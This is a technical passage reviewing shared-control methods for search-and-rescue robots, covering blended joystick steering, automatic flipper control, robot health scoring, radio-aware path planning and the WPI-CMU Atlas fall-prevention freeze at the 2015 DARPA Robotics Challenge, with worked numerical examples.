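Here *d* is the distance to the software's predicted goal, and *D* is the distance at which the software's confidence falls to zero. If *D* is 4 metres, the robot's share is 0.25 when it is 3 metres from the goal and 0.75 when it is 1 metre away. This suits a robot that is helping to reach a valve or a doorway, but it is less suitable for preventing collisions, because the risk of collision doesn't depend on how well the software has guessed the destination.

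Averaging also has two weaknesses. If the operator commands 0.8 metres per second towards a wall and the software commands a stop, an equal blend still drives the robot towards the wall at 0.4 metres per second. And if the operator steers left around a pillar while the software steers right, the two turns can cancel and the robot can hit the pillar, even though either turn alone would have avoided it. The software can therefore veto a command only if it can raise its own share to 1 or apply a separate guard to the blended command.

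### The Birmingham controller

Pappas and colleagues, most of them at the University of Birmingham, built their blend on VFH+, a 1998 improvement on the Vector Field Histogram method, which finds open directions around a robot. The controller works in seven steps.

1. A laser range finder fills in a grid centred on the robot, with 60 by 60 cells, each 10 centimetres across.
2. The software turns the contents of each cell into an arrow with a direction and a strength. It then adds the arrows up to show how much obstruction lies in each direction.
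3. It enlarges every obstacle by the robot's radius plus a safety distance, so that it can treat the robot as a point.
4. It marks each direction as open or blocked, filtering out stray readings, and discards directions that the robot could not turn into without hitting something.
5. It looks for gaps among the open directions. In a narrow gap, the only candidate is the middle. In a wide gap, there is one candidate towards each side, and straight ahead is a third if it lies between them.
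6. It gives each candidate a cost and chooses the cheapest.
7. It converts that direction into a forward speed and a rate of turn, blends each with the matching command from the operator's joypad, and sends the result to the motors.

In a hypothetical example of the fifth step, the software divides the view into 5-degree sectors, counted from the robot's right, so straight ahead is 90 degrees, or sector 18. A gap counts as wide if it spans at least 16 sectors. A gap from sector 16 to sector 24 is narrow, so the software aims for its middle, sector 20, which is 10 degrees left of straight ahead. A gap from sector 6 to sector 30 is wide, so the candidates are straight ahead and sectors 14 and 22, which are each 8 sectors (half of 16) in from an edge.

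The Birmingham team made two changes to VFH+. The method normally steers towards a goal, but someone exploring a disaster site often has none to enter. The team therefore fixed the goal at straight ahead, so the operator decides where to go and the software turns only when something is in the way. The team also reduced the robot radius used by the software. The simulated robot was a Husky, a long rectangular vehicle with a radius of about 530 millimetres, and at that radius the software had trouble in narrow corridors. The team lowered the figure to 400 millimetres, then added 10 percent for safety. This lets the robot through more passable gaps but leaves less margin at the corners.

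The team gave the operator and the software equal weight. The paper's weight applies to the operator's command, the reverse of *a* above, but at 0.5 this makes no difference. The paper suggests, from informal observation, that useful values lie between 0.3 and 0.7. The software might get more weight when the operator is overloaded or the radio is poor, and less in a tight corridor or when the robot is stuck.

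Three expert operators tested the controller in a simulated disaster site 24 metres square. Each drove four runs in teleoperation and four with the blend. The experimenters delayed the operators' commands by one second, cut the video to 2.5 frames per second and scattered obstacles that were not on the map. The operators finished in 158.3 seconds on average with the blend and 205.1 without it, and average collisions per run fell from 2.8 to 0.25. In plain teleoperation, they tended to correct a turn before they had seen its effect, then correct it again, and weave into walls even in straight corridors.

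The effect is large, but the evidence comes from three people. The statistical tests use 12 pairs of runs, which provide a lot of information about these three operators but little about how much others would vary. The severe delay is a fair imitation of a bad link, but it is also the condition in which the robot's help is most useful.

### A refusal that the operator does not notice

Informal observations from the same experiment suggest that the robot's actions did not seem to contradict the operators' commands. The operators largely felt the robot was steering itself, and they only had to indicate a general direction. They knew they were getting help but could not tell which of their commands the software had changed.

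If an operator lets a robot drift towards the right-hand wall of a corridor, the joystick command might be 0.6 metres per second with a right turn of 0.2 radians per second, while the software's command is the same speed with a left turn of 0.2. When the two commands have equal weight, the turns cancel and the robot drives straight ahead at 0.6 metres per second. It has completely refused the right turn without stopping, showing a message or vibrating the joystick. On a screen that updates every 0.4 seconds with a one-second delay, the operator can't easily tell whether the turn has been refused or is only delayed.

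If the operator was drifting by mistake, this is close to ideal, because it prevents the collision without taking any time or attention. It works less well when the operator meant to turn, perhaps towards a gap behind a hanging sheet of plastic that the laser registers as solid. In safe mode, the robot would stop and the operator could start looking for the reason. With the blend, the robot seems sluggish, and the operator will probably push the stick harder. A right turn of 0.6 blended with the software's 0.2 to the left gives a net 0.2 to the right, so pushing harder gets the robot through the plastic, but it would also drive the robot into a real wall. The operator has overridden the guard without knowing that the software was steering the other way or whether that was correct.

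*Sharing but Not Caring* (Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues, 2025) lists the Birmingham controller among the blends that do not guarantee complete safety. A blend could also use a joystick like Idaho's that vibrates more strongly as the two commands diverge. This would make control somewhat less smooth, but only when the commands differ.

### Predicting where the operator wants to go

Blended control responds to each command as it comes, so the operator has to keep steering. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Control Framework for Mobile Robots with Planning-Level Intention Prediction*, tried to reduce that effort by having the robot predict where the operator wants it to go and drive there itself.

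The robot starts with a map and a final goal and follows its own path. When the operator takes the stick, for example to look at a possible victim, the software records the robot's recent track. Twice a second, it classifies the operator's steering as a small correction or a new route. For a new route, it predicts a cone-shaped area ahead where the operator probably wants to go. It picks the free point on the cone's far edge that is nearest the final goal and plans a path through that point to the goal. If the operator agrees with the path shown on the screen, they let go of the stick. The team trained the prediction software by trial and error in simulation, using computer-generated routes instead of recordings of people.

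A separate part of the software handles safety while the operator steers. Once the operator's command has passed a check for minimum clearance, the software compares possible movements and chooses the one with the lowest cost:

cost = 1 − clearance + clearance × mismatch

Clearance and mismatch (how far the movement departs from the operator's command) both run from 0 to 1. Suppose the exact command would leave a clearance of 0.3. Its mismatch is 0, so its cost is 0.7. A movement that departs from the command by 0.4 but leaves a clearance of 0.7 has a cost of 0.3 + 0.28 = 0.58, so the robot makes that movement instead. In the open, the exact command might have a clearance of 0.9 and a cost of only 0.1, and the robot follows it. The operator's influence therefore shrinks near obstacles, whereas an equal blend would keep it at one half.

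Ten people aged 21 to 25 tried the system on a small wheeled robot, a TurtleBot 4, in a mock search of an indoor area about 5 metres square. They had to find three markers among foam boxes and then drive to a final goal. They had their hands on the controls for an average of 51.6 seconds with intention prediction, compared with 130.3 seconds with direct control. They also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration on the NASA-TLX with intention prediction. The average run was shorter too, at 102.4 seconds compared with 132.1, but the difference among the methods was not statistically significant (p = 0.061).

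The direct-control condition already included obstacle avoidance, so the saving in hands-on time came from the robot's planning and not from refusing bad commands. Some of the saving was inevitable, because a robot that moves only when steered keeps the operator's hands busy for nearly the whole run. The order of the trials may also have contributed, since every participant did the direct-control runs first and later saw the same arrangements of markers again. A simpler version, which made a new plan whenever the operator intervened, did almost as well in the arena, with 57.4 seconds of hands-on time. In simulated narrow passages, it replanned about 30 times per run, compared with about 6 for the trained version, and sometimes replaced a correct path, so the operator had to fix the mistake.

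Zhang and colleagues say that their method works best when the operator moves in a steady direction. It can misread an operator who reverses, suddenly changes their mind, or looks into an open area before deciding whether to enter, all of which searchers do. The robot also had an accurate map, and the participants had seen the room beforehand. A rescue team can't count on either after a collapse.

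### When sharing did no better than switching

Kalliokoski and colleagues compared shared control with a simpler method, switching between autonomous and manual driving. Their simulated telepresence robot, which carried a camera for a remote visitor, drove itself along a forest path. It could not detect pools of toxic waste or people standing in its way, so the operator, who wore a virtual-reality headset, had to keep it clear of them. In the switching condition, the operator pressed a button, drove by hand and then gave control back. In the shared condition, the robot kept driving while the operator used the joystick to mark a line up to 5 metres to its left or right. The path planner then gave that line preference over the surrounding ground when it chose a new path.

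The joystick never controls the motors directly, so this is not a blend. The software adds the operator's preference to the penalty for known obstacles and never lets it reduce that penalty. An operator can therefore ask the robot to keep left but can't make it drive into a wall it has detected. The team chose this design because participants had complained that the previous version went back to its own path as soon as they stopped steering, which they described as "fighting against the robot."

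Twenty people completed each of two studies, both with a one-second delay on the controls. In the first, the mean NASA-TLX workload score was 48.5 with shared control and 50.9 with switching, and the times were 283 and 287 seconds. In the second, participants also had to spot animals, to test whether shared control would free their attention. The workload scores were 50.6 with shared control and 50.3 with switching, and the times were 324 and 335 seconds. None of these differences was significant. Across both studies, 21 of the 40 participants preferred switching.

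A non-significant result can mean that a study was too small, so the team also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real difference and no difference. The factors for workload were 0.21 and 0.18, so the data were about five times more likely if the two methods were equally demanding. This is moderate to strong evidence that the methods did not differ in workload, at least for a virtual robot on a clear path.

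The two 2025 results don't conflict, because the studies used different baselines. Zhang and colleagues compared a robot that could drive itself with one that needed constant steering, and found that the self-driving robot cut operators' hands-on time by more than half. In the study by Kalliokoski and colleagues, the robot drove itself in both conditions, and how people intervened made no measurable difference. Idaho's novices also did better when the robot led. In all three cases, the gain seems to come more from having the robot do the routine driving than from mixing its commands with the operator's. Participants who preferred switching often said it gave them a stronger sense of control, while some who preferred sharing found it easier to move a path than to steer a robot that responded a second late.

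## Robots that handle their own local faults

In blended steering, the operator and software share one task. Designers can also divide the tasks, so that the operator steers while software manages the parts of the robot that are hard to see or control from a distance. The tracked robots of two European research projects, NIFTi and the later TRADR, work this way.

The main robot in *MIOM*, by Gianni, Nardi and colleagues, is the Absolem, which has two main tracks, four flippers, a rotating laser scanner and a camera that covers all directions. *MIOM* describes two ways to drive it besides teleoperation. In a shared mode, the operator steers while the software sets the flippers, or the other way round. In autonomous mode, the software follows a path and adjusts the flippers to the ground along it. The operator still chooses where the robot goes, either by giving a planner a goal or by drawing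 the path on a 3D map.

### How the TRADR robot sets its flippers

In *Controlling Robot Morphology from Incomplete Measurements* (Pecka, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2016), the operator commands speed and heading, and the software picks one of five flipper configurations. These consist of four shapes, one of which has a soft and a stiff version.

The software learned from a person who drove the robot over obstacles by hand and chose the configurations. Each choice earned a reward, which combined the person's judgement of whether it was safe with penalties for steep pitch and rough motion. A method called Q-learning then estimated a score for each configuration in each situation. The score counts the immediate reward plus the rewards likely to follow, with later ones counting for less. The software improves its estimates by repeating this calculation:

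new score = old score + α × (reward + γ × best score in the next situation − old score)

Here α sets how fast the estimate changes and γ sets how much the future counts. For example, if α is 0.5, γ is 0.9, the old score is 0.6, the reward is 0.2 and the best next score is 1, the new score is 0.6 + 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.6) = 0.85.

On the move, the robot goes through these steps:

1. It turns its laser scans into a height map of the ground nearby, an area of 50 by 200 centimetres in 10-centimetre tiles. It adds its speed, roll, pitch, flipper angles and motor currents.
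2. For each configuration, it estimates how likely each possible score is. Water, smoke or an obstructed view can leave tiles empty, and the more heights are missing, the more widely the possible scores generally spread.
3. It rules out any configuration that isn't likely enough to score zero or more, because a negative score means danger. The limit might be 80 percent.
4. It uses the remaining configuration with the highest expected score.
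5. If none remains, it reaches out with its arm, touches the ground to fill in missing heights, and tries again.
6. If it has measured all the heights and still finds no safe configuration, it asks the operator to set the flippers by hand.

Suppose one configuration has an expected score of 3 and a 70 percent chance of being safe, and another has an expected score of 2 and a 90 percent chance. The robot uses the second. If smoke then hides part of the ground and the second configuration's chance of being safe falls to 60 percent, the robot starts probing.

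Probing with the arm is a mild form of refusal, because the robot stops even if the operator is holding the stick forward. It has to stand still to probe, since the arm must be in its transport position whenever the robot moves. The robot then either drives on or gives the operator control of the flippers. But the operator gets control on the ground that is hardest for the software to handle, and may have less information about that ground through a camera than the software has.

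The team's real-world tests covered 775 metres of rough obstacles in a little over 115 minutes of robot time. *Touching without vision* (Šalanský, Kubelka and colleagues, 2016) describes lost or degraded sensor data about the ground as a common failure at disaster sites.

### Safety against speed, and against an expert

The same Prague group also tried to teach a robot safe flipper movements before it touched a real obstacle. In *Autonomous Flipper Control with Safety Constraints*, Pecka, Šalanský and colleagues (2016) used a deliberately pessimistic simulator, which may reject a safe movement but should never approve a dangerous one. It marked a run as unsafe if the robot toppled, hit something hard or struck a delicate part such as a sensor. The controller used only the body's pitch and the height of the terrain about 20 centimetres ahead. It was rewarded for the distance the robot covered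 in 30 seconds while crossing a wooden pallet.

In most of the experiments, the team asked for an average safety of at least 80 percent. When it dropped this requirement, safety quickly fell to almost zero, and one of these runs earned a higher reward than any of the safe ones. The robot crossed faster but hit the ground too hard. An operator racing to reach a casualty might accept that, so even a robot that only protects itself can work against what the operator wants. Even with the requirement, average safety was below 80 percent most of the time, so the team checked each candidate in the simulator before trying it on the real robot.

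Ten years later, Číhala and colleagues compared this controller with 12 others. They rated each crossing from 0 to 1 by averaging scores for shock, tilt and the gap between the robot's body and the ground. On a real pallet, an expert who set all four flippers by hand scored 0.81. The best automatic controller scored 0.72, and the 2016 one scored 0.64. The robot had only flippers and no main tracks, so the researchers had to adapt many of the controllers to it. The expert also watched the robot from outside, which an operator in a truck cannot do. The result suggests that automatic flipper control is not yet as good as a skilled driver with a clear view, but we can infer little from it about a driver who has only the robot's cameras.

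The case for automation rests more on the operator's workload. In the simulated course of *Manual, Semi or Fully Autonomous Flipper Control*, hand control had a quality score of 0.77 and a load of 0.55, where 1 is the heaviest load. When the operator only switched between two automatic behaviours for the front flippers, quality was 0.74 and load was 0.40. The paper also concludes that poor automation increases the load, and gives the worst controller an average of 0.68. But every failed obstacle counted as a load of 1, and this controller failed on seven of the 13. On the six it crossed, the load averaged 0.31, compared with 0.53 for hand control on the same six. The simulator figures therefore don't demonstrate that poor automation increases the load, although the team's field experience supports that conclusion.

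### Taking over the flippers when stuck

The "anti-stuck" mode, which pushes the flippers down to free a stuck robot, overrides whatever configuration the operator chose. In the 2025 simulation, an operator who chose among five preset positions failed on six of the 13 obstacles without this mode and on none with it. Sometimes the mode freed the robot, but the previous flipper setting then put the body back on the same obstacle, where it could get stuck again.

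Pushing all the flippers down could also tip the robot, so Číhala and colleagues' 2026 controller gives levelling priority over digging. If the levelling command would raise a flipper at 0.6 radians per second and the digging command would lower it at 2, the software cuts the digging command to 0.3, half the levelling command, and the flipper still rises at 0.3 radians per second. After eight seconds of digging without success, the software raises the flippers for 2.5 seconds, then tries again.

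The software takes over the flippers but leaves the steering to the operator. It digs only while the operator is commanding movement, so an operator who disagrees can stop it by letting go of the stick.

### Robot vitals and robot health

Other faults can build up more gradually than getting stuck. In *Robot Vitals and Robot Health*, Ramesh, Stolkin and Chiou (2022) borrowed an idea from hospitals, where staff combine pulse, temperature and other vital signs into a score of how ill a patient is. Their software monitors five signals and converts each into a probability that the robot is in trouble.

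| Signal | Fault it may reveal | When the probability is high |
|---|---|---|
| Change in distance to the goal | The robot is stuck or going the wrong way | The distance stops falling or grows |
| Vertical jerk | Rough ground that could topple the robot | Vertical acceleration changes suddenly |
| Change in the gap between two position estimates | The wheels are spinning in place | The gap keeps changing for 4 to 5 seconds |
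| Speed | A halt, or a motor or brake fault | Speed stays near zero or above the maximum for over 3 seconds |
| Noise in the laser readings | An unreliable map | Noise reaches about twice a harmless level |

For the gap between position estimates, the probability rises by 0.2 for each second that the gap keeps changing, reaching 1 after five seconds. For speed, the probability follows an S-shaped curve, with a one-second halt giving about 0.1 and a four-second halt about 0.9. This prevents a brief stop at a corner from triggering an alarm.

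The software adds the five probabilities and scales the total to get one overall probability, *P*. It calculates the robot's health over a period by adding up this quantity for each moment:

health = sum of P × log P

Health is zero when *P* is zero for all five signals, and it becomes more negative as moderate trouble builds up. At high values of *P*, however, the score moves back toward zero. With natural logarithms, a *P* of 0.1 contributes −0.23 and a *P* of 0.37 contributes −0.37, but a *P* of 0.8 contributes only −0.18, and a *P* of 1 contributes nothing. A robot in which all five signals pointed to failure could therefore appear healthy. Using the score as an alarm would require preventing this, perhaps by using *P* itself.

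The team tested the measure on a Husky, a four-wheeled robot that drove itself from one point to another. In simulation, they added uneven ground, laser noise or both, with 15 runs per condition. Without these problems, the robot took 40 seconds on average and had a mean health of −0.7. With both, mean health ranged from −1.22 to −1.48. Across all the runs, health and completion time had a correlation of −0.93, meaning that runs with worse health strongly tended to take longer.

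The real robot had no sensor for vertical jerk, so it used the other four signals. It drove 14 runs at each of three difficulty levels, ranging from ordinary obstacles to a high-friction rubber mat combined with laser noise. The correlation was −0.77. Five runs failed, all at the two harder levels. Health fell below −1.4 when the robot failed or was briefly stuck.

These correlations are strong partly because two of the signals register that the robot has stopped or is not getting closer to its goal, and such a robot tends to finish late anyway. The team also compared averages over whole runs, which doesn't test whether a warning would come early enough to act on. Low health triggered nothing in these experiments, but Ramesh and colleagues suggest that it could start a recovery routine, call the operator or change the level of autonomy. The signal that tracks progress toward a goal may be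 missing when a robot is teleoperated, because an operator who is exploring often hasn't entered a goal.

### When operator and software compensate for each other's faults

Some faults must be handled before the robot can return to the workshop. A defective motion sensor makes the robot's estimate of its position and heading drift, so its automatic steering goes wrong, while a weak radio link delays the operator's commands. In *A Blended Human-Robot Shared Control Framework to Handle Drift and Latency*, Abou Allaban, Dimitrov and Padır (2018) blended the operator's commands with the software's so that each could offset the other's errors. The operator can see the robot veer and correct its course, and the software can react to a nearby obstacle without waiting for a delayed command.

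The operator's share of control depended on the distance to the goal, *d*, and on the difference between the two commands, *Δ*:

operator's share = max(0, 1 − d/15) × max(0, 1 − (Δ/3)²)

At 3 metres from the goal, with a difference of 1.5, the share is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The operator therefore has less influence the more strongly the two disagree, and volunteers noticed resistance when they tried a different route. Eventually the software recalculated its path and went along with them. (The formula as printed gives the operator more control near the goal, but the paper's discussion describes the opposite and suggests it as the cause of users' frustration.)

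In a first study, 12 volunteers aged 18 to 24 drove a small robot around an obstacle and through a doorway. With blending, they still got through when the researchers added up to two seconds of delay or made the robot's heading drift, although most disturbances slowed them down. The researchers report, from informal testing rather than timed runs, that the robot was almost impossible to control accurately with a delay and no blending.

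A second study used a robot with a defective motion sensor and a delay of 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Fourteen volunteers drove it through a construction area and a laboratory with people walking about. All finished without a collision, but blending made no significant difference to their times (p = 0.81 in the construction area and 0.09 in the laboratory). The results suggest that blending keeps a faulty robot usable, although the volunteers could see the robot directly.

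### Driving back into radio range

When the radio fails completely, the operator can neither help the robot nor object to what it does. Crews then either abandon the robot or rely on it to retrace its path. *RCAMP* (Caccamo, Parasuraman and colleagues, 2017) describes a planner for the TRADR robot that predicts where the signal is likely to be good, so the robot can head there without knowing where the transmitters are.

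The robot records the signal strength as it drives. After about 5 metres, it has enough readings to estimate the strength in places it hasn't visited, along with how uncertain each estimate is. The software keeps adding readings, up to a limit, while the link works. If the link drops, it discards older ones, because a transmitter may have failed or somebody may have moved it. The planner then weighs distance, terrain and radio together. In simplified form:

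cost of a stretch = length × terrain penalty × radio penalty

radio penalty = 1 + weight × confidence × shortfall

The shortfall runs from 0 where the predicted signal is best to 1 where it is worst. Suppose the weight is 2, the confidence is 0.8 and the terrain is equally easy everywhere. A 40-metre route with a shortfall of 0.75 has a radio penalty of 2.2, which multiplies its length to give a score of 88. A 60-metre detour with a shortfall of 0.1 has a penalty of 1.16 and a lower score of about 70, so the robot takes the detour. If the planner is slow to find any path, the radio penalty gradually decreases so that good reception doesn't become a requirement.

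If the robot has already lost the link, the software sets the transmitter as its goal if its location is known, and otherwise the robot's starting point. The robot then drives towards a place where it can probably reconnect. If the operator had set a destination, the robot continues there afterwards.

Caccamo and colleagues tested three situations in simulation. In one, the shortest route past a damaged building ran outside radio coverage. In another, a transmitter failed while the robot was on its way. An ordinary planner lost the link both times, while the new planner kept the robot in range of a working transmitter. In the third, an operator manually drove the robot out of range. The robot went back until it reconnected, then drove to the goal. They ran several trials but show the results as example paths and signal readings, with no success rate. The simulated signal only approximates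 how real buildings reflect and block radio.

In the third situation, self-protection becomes a refusal, because the operator's last command was to go forward and the robot went back. The software let the operator drive out of range and acted only once the link was gone, when the alternative was probably a robot stranded out of reach. Turning back is therefore easy to defend in most cases, but harder if the operator meant to cross a short dead zone to reach a casualty on the other side. The robot would still go there after reconnecting if the operator had entered the destination, but with only joystick input the software has no information about the plan, and the robot may abandon a nearly finished search.

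This kind of planner might have helped Quince, the robot that could not return after its cable broke at Fukushima, but only if Quince had also carried a radio for reconnecting.

### What firefighters left switched on

In *Experience in System Design for Human-Robot Teaming in Urban Search & Rescue*, Kruijff, Janíček and colleagues describe three rounds of NIFTi trials with German and Italian fire services in 2011. In January, at the Dortmund fire department's training centre, firefighters explored a mock tunnel accident using only teleoperation. They spent about half their time navigating, which was one reason the researchers developed more autonomy for the robots. In July, teams of first responders and scientists searched several sites, including a residential building that was supposedly on fire. The robots were again fully teleoperated because the researchers wanted to study how the people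 worked together.

Autonomous navigation was available in December, in a real tunnel filled with smoke, debris and crashed cars. Italian firefighters with 45 minutes of training had 40 minutes to assess the scene with a ground robot and a drone. The ground robot had a task planner and a path planner, and it could report what it saw and give basic feedback in speech. It also took spoken commands, though a hidden person stood in for the speech recogniser. The paper doesn't list automatic flipper control among the functions in use.

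All the operators began at a high level of autonomy and took back control after about 5 metres, when the path became harder and there was more to look at. Kruijff and colleagues suggest that the navigation may have been too slow or unreliable, or that the firefighters may not have trusted or understood it. The firefighters often could not tell whether the robot had reached its goal or why it was failing. The trial cannot distinguish between these explanations, but either would make teleoperation a sensible choice.

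In a later trial, Gianni and colleagues sent a TRADR robot into a collapsed hospital at Calambrone in Italy. Ten operators, described in the paper both as rescue responders and as "skilled operators", searched for dummies and signs marking dangerous sources. The robot could analyse terrain, plan and follow paths, and adjust its flippers automatically, and the operators could correct each of these functions. At first they relied on the planners, switching between them and asking for new paths. After repeated failures, they added waypoints or drew the path themselves. They often limited the robot's speed, and they mostly used the direct driving controls to stop the robot or position its flippers.

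Operators are likely to resist automatic flipper control less than automatic navigation because it leaves them in charge of the search. An operator who chooses the route also chooses what the camera will see, and in the Dortmund trial firefighters drove the robot along paths much like those they would have walked. Few operators have a similar reason to care about flipper angles. Pecka and colleagues therefore designed their five-configuration controller for what they call "accepted autonomy", which reduces the operator's load without exceeding what operators will tolerate. The hospital trial only partly supports this reasoning, since operators did intervene in flipper control. Their interventions were measured in clicks, so we can't tell whether they were correcting bad choices or just being careful.

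Real deployments add only limited evidence about autonomy. After the 2012 earthquakes in northern Italy, an Absolem robot entered the church of San Francesco in Mirandola to assess structural damage. Gianni and colleagues show a photograph of it there but don't say which autonomous functions were on, so the mission isn't evidence for or against any of them.

In 2016, the TRADR team took ground robots and drones to Amatrice to help Italian firefighters assess historic buildings after another earthquake. In their published remarks on the mission, Caccamo and colleagues discuss the radio but don't say whether the robots set their own flippers or followed planned paths. The team almost certainly didn't use the lost-link planner, since a year later they had demonstrated it only in simulation and still planned to try it on real robots. At Amatrice, people had to keep moving the wireless access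 points so the robot could reconnect.

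## A humanoid that froze before it could fall

A tracked robot that gets stuck or loses its radio link usually stays upright while it waits for help. A robot on two legs has to balance even when it stands still, so it can topple by pressing a tool too hard against a wall. At the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge in June 2015, a humanoid entered by Team WPI-CMU ran software that continually checked for the risk of a fall. When a fall looked likely, the software cancelled the operator's movement command, held the robot still and let the operator decide what to do next.

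### A contest without safety ropes

DARPA, the US military's research agency, gave each robot an hour to complete eight tasks at a mock disaster site in California. The robot had to drive a car, get out of it, go through a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall with a power tool, do a surprise task, cross rubble and climb stairs. According to The Robot Report, only three of the 23 teams completed all eight, and DARPA degraded communications to imitate a disaster like Fukushima. Boston Engineering (2022), which led DARPA's study of how teams controlled their robots, notes that a 9600-baud line was always open. That was enough to send the robot's joint angles, but new camera images and laser scans arrived less often while the link was degraded.

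The rules banned safety ropes. IEEE Spectrum reported that on the first day people rushed in with a gantry to lift fallen robots, although one robot, CHIMP, got up by itself. Teams also received a ten-minute penalty for a fall. Boston Engineering found that robots in a stance that required active balance fell an average of 10.3 times per 100 attempts at moving about and 6.7 times per 100 attempts at handling objects. For robots standing on wheels, tracks or several legs, the averages were 2.4 and zero.

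WPI-CMU, a team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon University, used an Atlas, a two-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. In *No Falls, No Resets*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues describe a strategy of going just fast enough to finish within the hour. The robot took a 40-centimetre step every four seconds, or 0.1 metres per second, although it had walked reliably at 0.4 metres per second with the same controller. At the slower pace, the robot could pause at any point in its walk, which gave the operator time to deal with a problem.

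The operator could not feel the robot leaning on something. In *Shared Autonomy*, James describes operating an Atlas for another team, TRACLabs, at the 2013 trials. When the robot pushed hard on a wall, its torso shifted and the picture from its head cameras visibly moved, which helped to detect unsafe contact. An operator waiting for the next image could easily miss that movement or see it too late.

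### How the safety code worked

While the robot was using its arms, the software went through these steps:

1. It estimated the outside force on the robot. It compared the body's actual motion with the motion a simple model predicted, and treated the mismatch as a push on the centre of mass.
2. It combined this force with the position and speed of the centre of mass to calculate a point on the ground, the corrected capture point.
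3. It drew an outline around the corners of both feet and marked a smaller safe region inside it.
4. If the corrected capture point left the safe region, it cleared the joint movements in progress and froze the robot in its current pose.
5. It kept the balance controller running while the operator worked out how to recover.

The last step matters because a robot with locked joints and no balance control could topple. Feng, Xinjilefu and colleagues explain in *Optimization based controller design and implementation for the Atlas robot* that the controller also routinely used the force estimate to compensate for unplanned forces and for errors in its model of the robot's centre of mass. The robot could therefore drag a cable or push through a spring-loaded door without setting off the alarm each time.

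The calculation treats the robot as an inverted pendulum, a single mass balanced above the ground at a constant height:

acceleration = (centre of mass + force offset − centre of pressure) × g / height

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and the positions are measured along the ground. The centre of pressure is the point where the ground's upward push on the feet is centred. The robot can move it by pressing harder with its heels or toes, but not beyond the edge of its feet. The force offset expresses the outside push as a distance:

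force offset = force × height / (mass × g)

If the robot is tipping backwards, the centre of pressure has to be further back than the centre of mass plus the offset to slow it down. Solving the equation shows where the centre of pressure must be for the body to come to rest:

corrected capture point = centre of mass + velocity × √(height / g) + force offset

If this point lies beyond the feet and the push continues, the robot cannot stay upright by shifting pressure under its soles. It has to take a step, hold on to something or stop the push. The safe region is smaller than the area of the feet so that the software can act before the point gets that far.

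The Idaho robot's resistance limit also stopped a movement that met too much force, but the operator set that limit at a fixed amount. WPI-CMU's guard relates the force to the robot's balance. The same push might be harmless when the robot is leaning into it but dangerous when the robot is already moving backwards.

### A worked example

Suppose a 150-kilogram robot has its centre of mass 1 metre above the ground and is pressing a drill into a wall. We measure distances backwards from the middle of its feet. The feet extend 12 centimetres back and the safe region 8 centimetres. (These numbers are illustrative, not the team's.)

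The centre of mass is 2 centimetres back and moving backwards at 5 centimetres per second. Multiplying that speed by √(1/9.8), or about 0.32 seconds, adds 1.6 centimetres. The wall pushes back with 60 newtons, which adds 60 × 1 / (150 × 9.8) ≈ 0.041 metres, or 4.1 centimetres. The corrected capture point is 7.7 centimetres back, just inside the safe region. The drill then jams and the push rises to 90 newtons.

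| Situation | Centre of mass (cm) | Capture point without force (cm) | Corrected capture point (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drill pressing with 60 newtons | 2.0 | 3.6 | 7.7 |
| Drill jams, push rises to 90 newtons | 2.0 | 3.6 | 9.7 |
| Robot frozen and at rest, push still 90 newtons | 2.5 | 2.5 | 8.6 |
| Operator has withdrawn the arm | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

At 9.7 centimetres, the software freezes the robot. The push remains, but it has stopped growing because the arm has stopped, and 8.6 centimetres is still within the feet. The robot can stand like this until the operator pulls the drill out.

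### Why simpler warnings failed

In the example, the centre of mass barely moves when the drill jams. Atkeson and colleagues found that tracking the centre of mass usually gives a warning too late, because it leaves out how fast the body is moving. Adding the force offset to the centre of mass does not fix this. The ordinary capture point includes speed but leaves out the push, which was the whole problem in the drill incident described below.

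The centre of pressure does respond to a push, and sensors in the feet can measure it, but the measurement is noisy and gave too many false alarms. It can show that a foot is tipping, but a foot can tip without the robot falling. During the recovery from the drill incident, the centre of pressure moved away from the safe region, as if the robot were about to fall again, while the corrected capture point moved back towards the middle. A guard based on the centre of pressure might have frozen the robot while the operator was steadying it.

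This comparison rests mainly on the recording of one event. The paper does not report how often the corrected capture point raised a false alarm, which would matter to a rescue team because every needless freeze takes time from the search.

### The door frame and the drill

The robot went through doors sideways because it had wide shoulders and swayed a lot as it walked. In the rehearsal for the Finals, the padded cage protecting its head caught on the door frame. Just before the robot was due to lift a foot, the software detected a large change in the sideways force. It stopped the walk with both feet still on the ground, and the operator then freed the robot using manual control.

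If the robot had lifted its foot as planned, it would have been standing on one leg with its head jammed against the frame. It stopped a moment earlier, so a person could still recover it.

The drill incident came during the second scored run. The robot's electrically powered right forearm failed mechanically as the cutting movement began. The uncontrolled forearm wedged the drill into the wall and pushed the robot backwards. When the corrected capture point left the safe region, the software froze the robot. The operator then moved it back to a stable stance. The team lost the point for cutting the hole, but the robot went on to the next task.

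Atkeson and colleagues write that the warning system twice saved the robot from falling at the Finals. Nobody can be sure it would have fallen, since the team did not repeat the incidents with the system switched off. Their claim is convincing for the drill incident, though, because the recording shows the balance measure moving steadily towards the edge of the feet until the robot froze, then moving back during the recovery.

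Neither incident was clearly an operator's mistake. The forearm broke, and the paper does not say whether a person or the software had misjudged the robot's path through the door. In both cases, the operator had given a reasonable command that the robot could no longer carry out safely. This makes the refusal easier to accept than one that overrules someone's judgement, because continuing to push would not have made the hole in the wall that the operator wanted.

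The team designed the freeze for trouble that the robot causes itself. In its experience, humanoids often fall because they push or pull themselves over, and stopping the movement usually keeps the danger from growing. Freezing is less suitable when something else, such as a person or a shifting floor, pushes the robot, because it may need to take a quick step instead. Atkeson and colleagues call telling these situations apart an open research question, especially without touch sensors all over the robot's body.

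### The bad step that people caught

On the first day, the robot was crossing a field of tilted cinder blocks when one foot came down at an angle across two blocks instead of flat on one. The team thinks something shortened the step, perhaps the heel touching the ground on the way. The operators quickly noticed and stopped the robot. They worked out a way to recover, and the robot carried it out without falling.

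The balance controller had kept the robot upright on the poor foothold long enough for people to intervene. The team had put cameras on the robot's knees, and one clearly showed the operators the foot straddling the gap. The interface also showed the mismatch between the planned step and the actual one.

Predicting a fall is harder while a robot is walking. The corrected capture point moves a lot during a normal step, so leaving a fixed region is not a reliable sign of trouble. Atkeson and colleagues suggest comparing its movement with what is expected at that stage of the step. They also list other signs that software could use, including unusual forces on the feet and a hand or foot far from where it should be.

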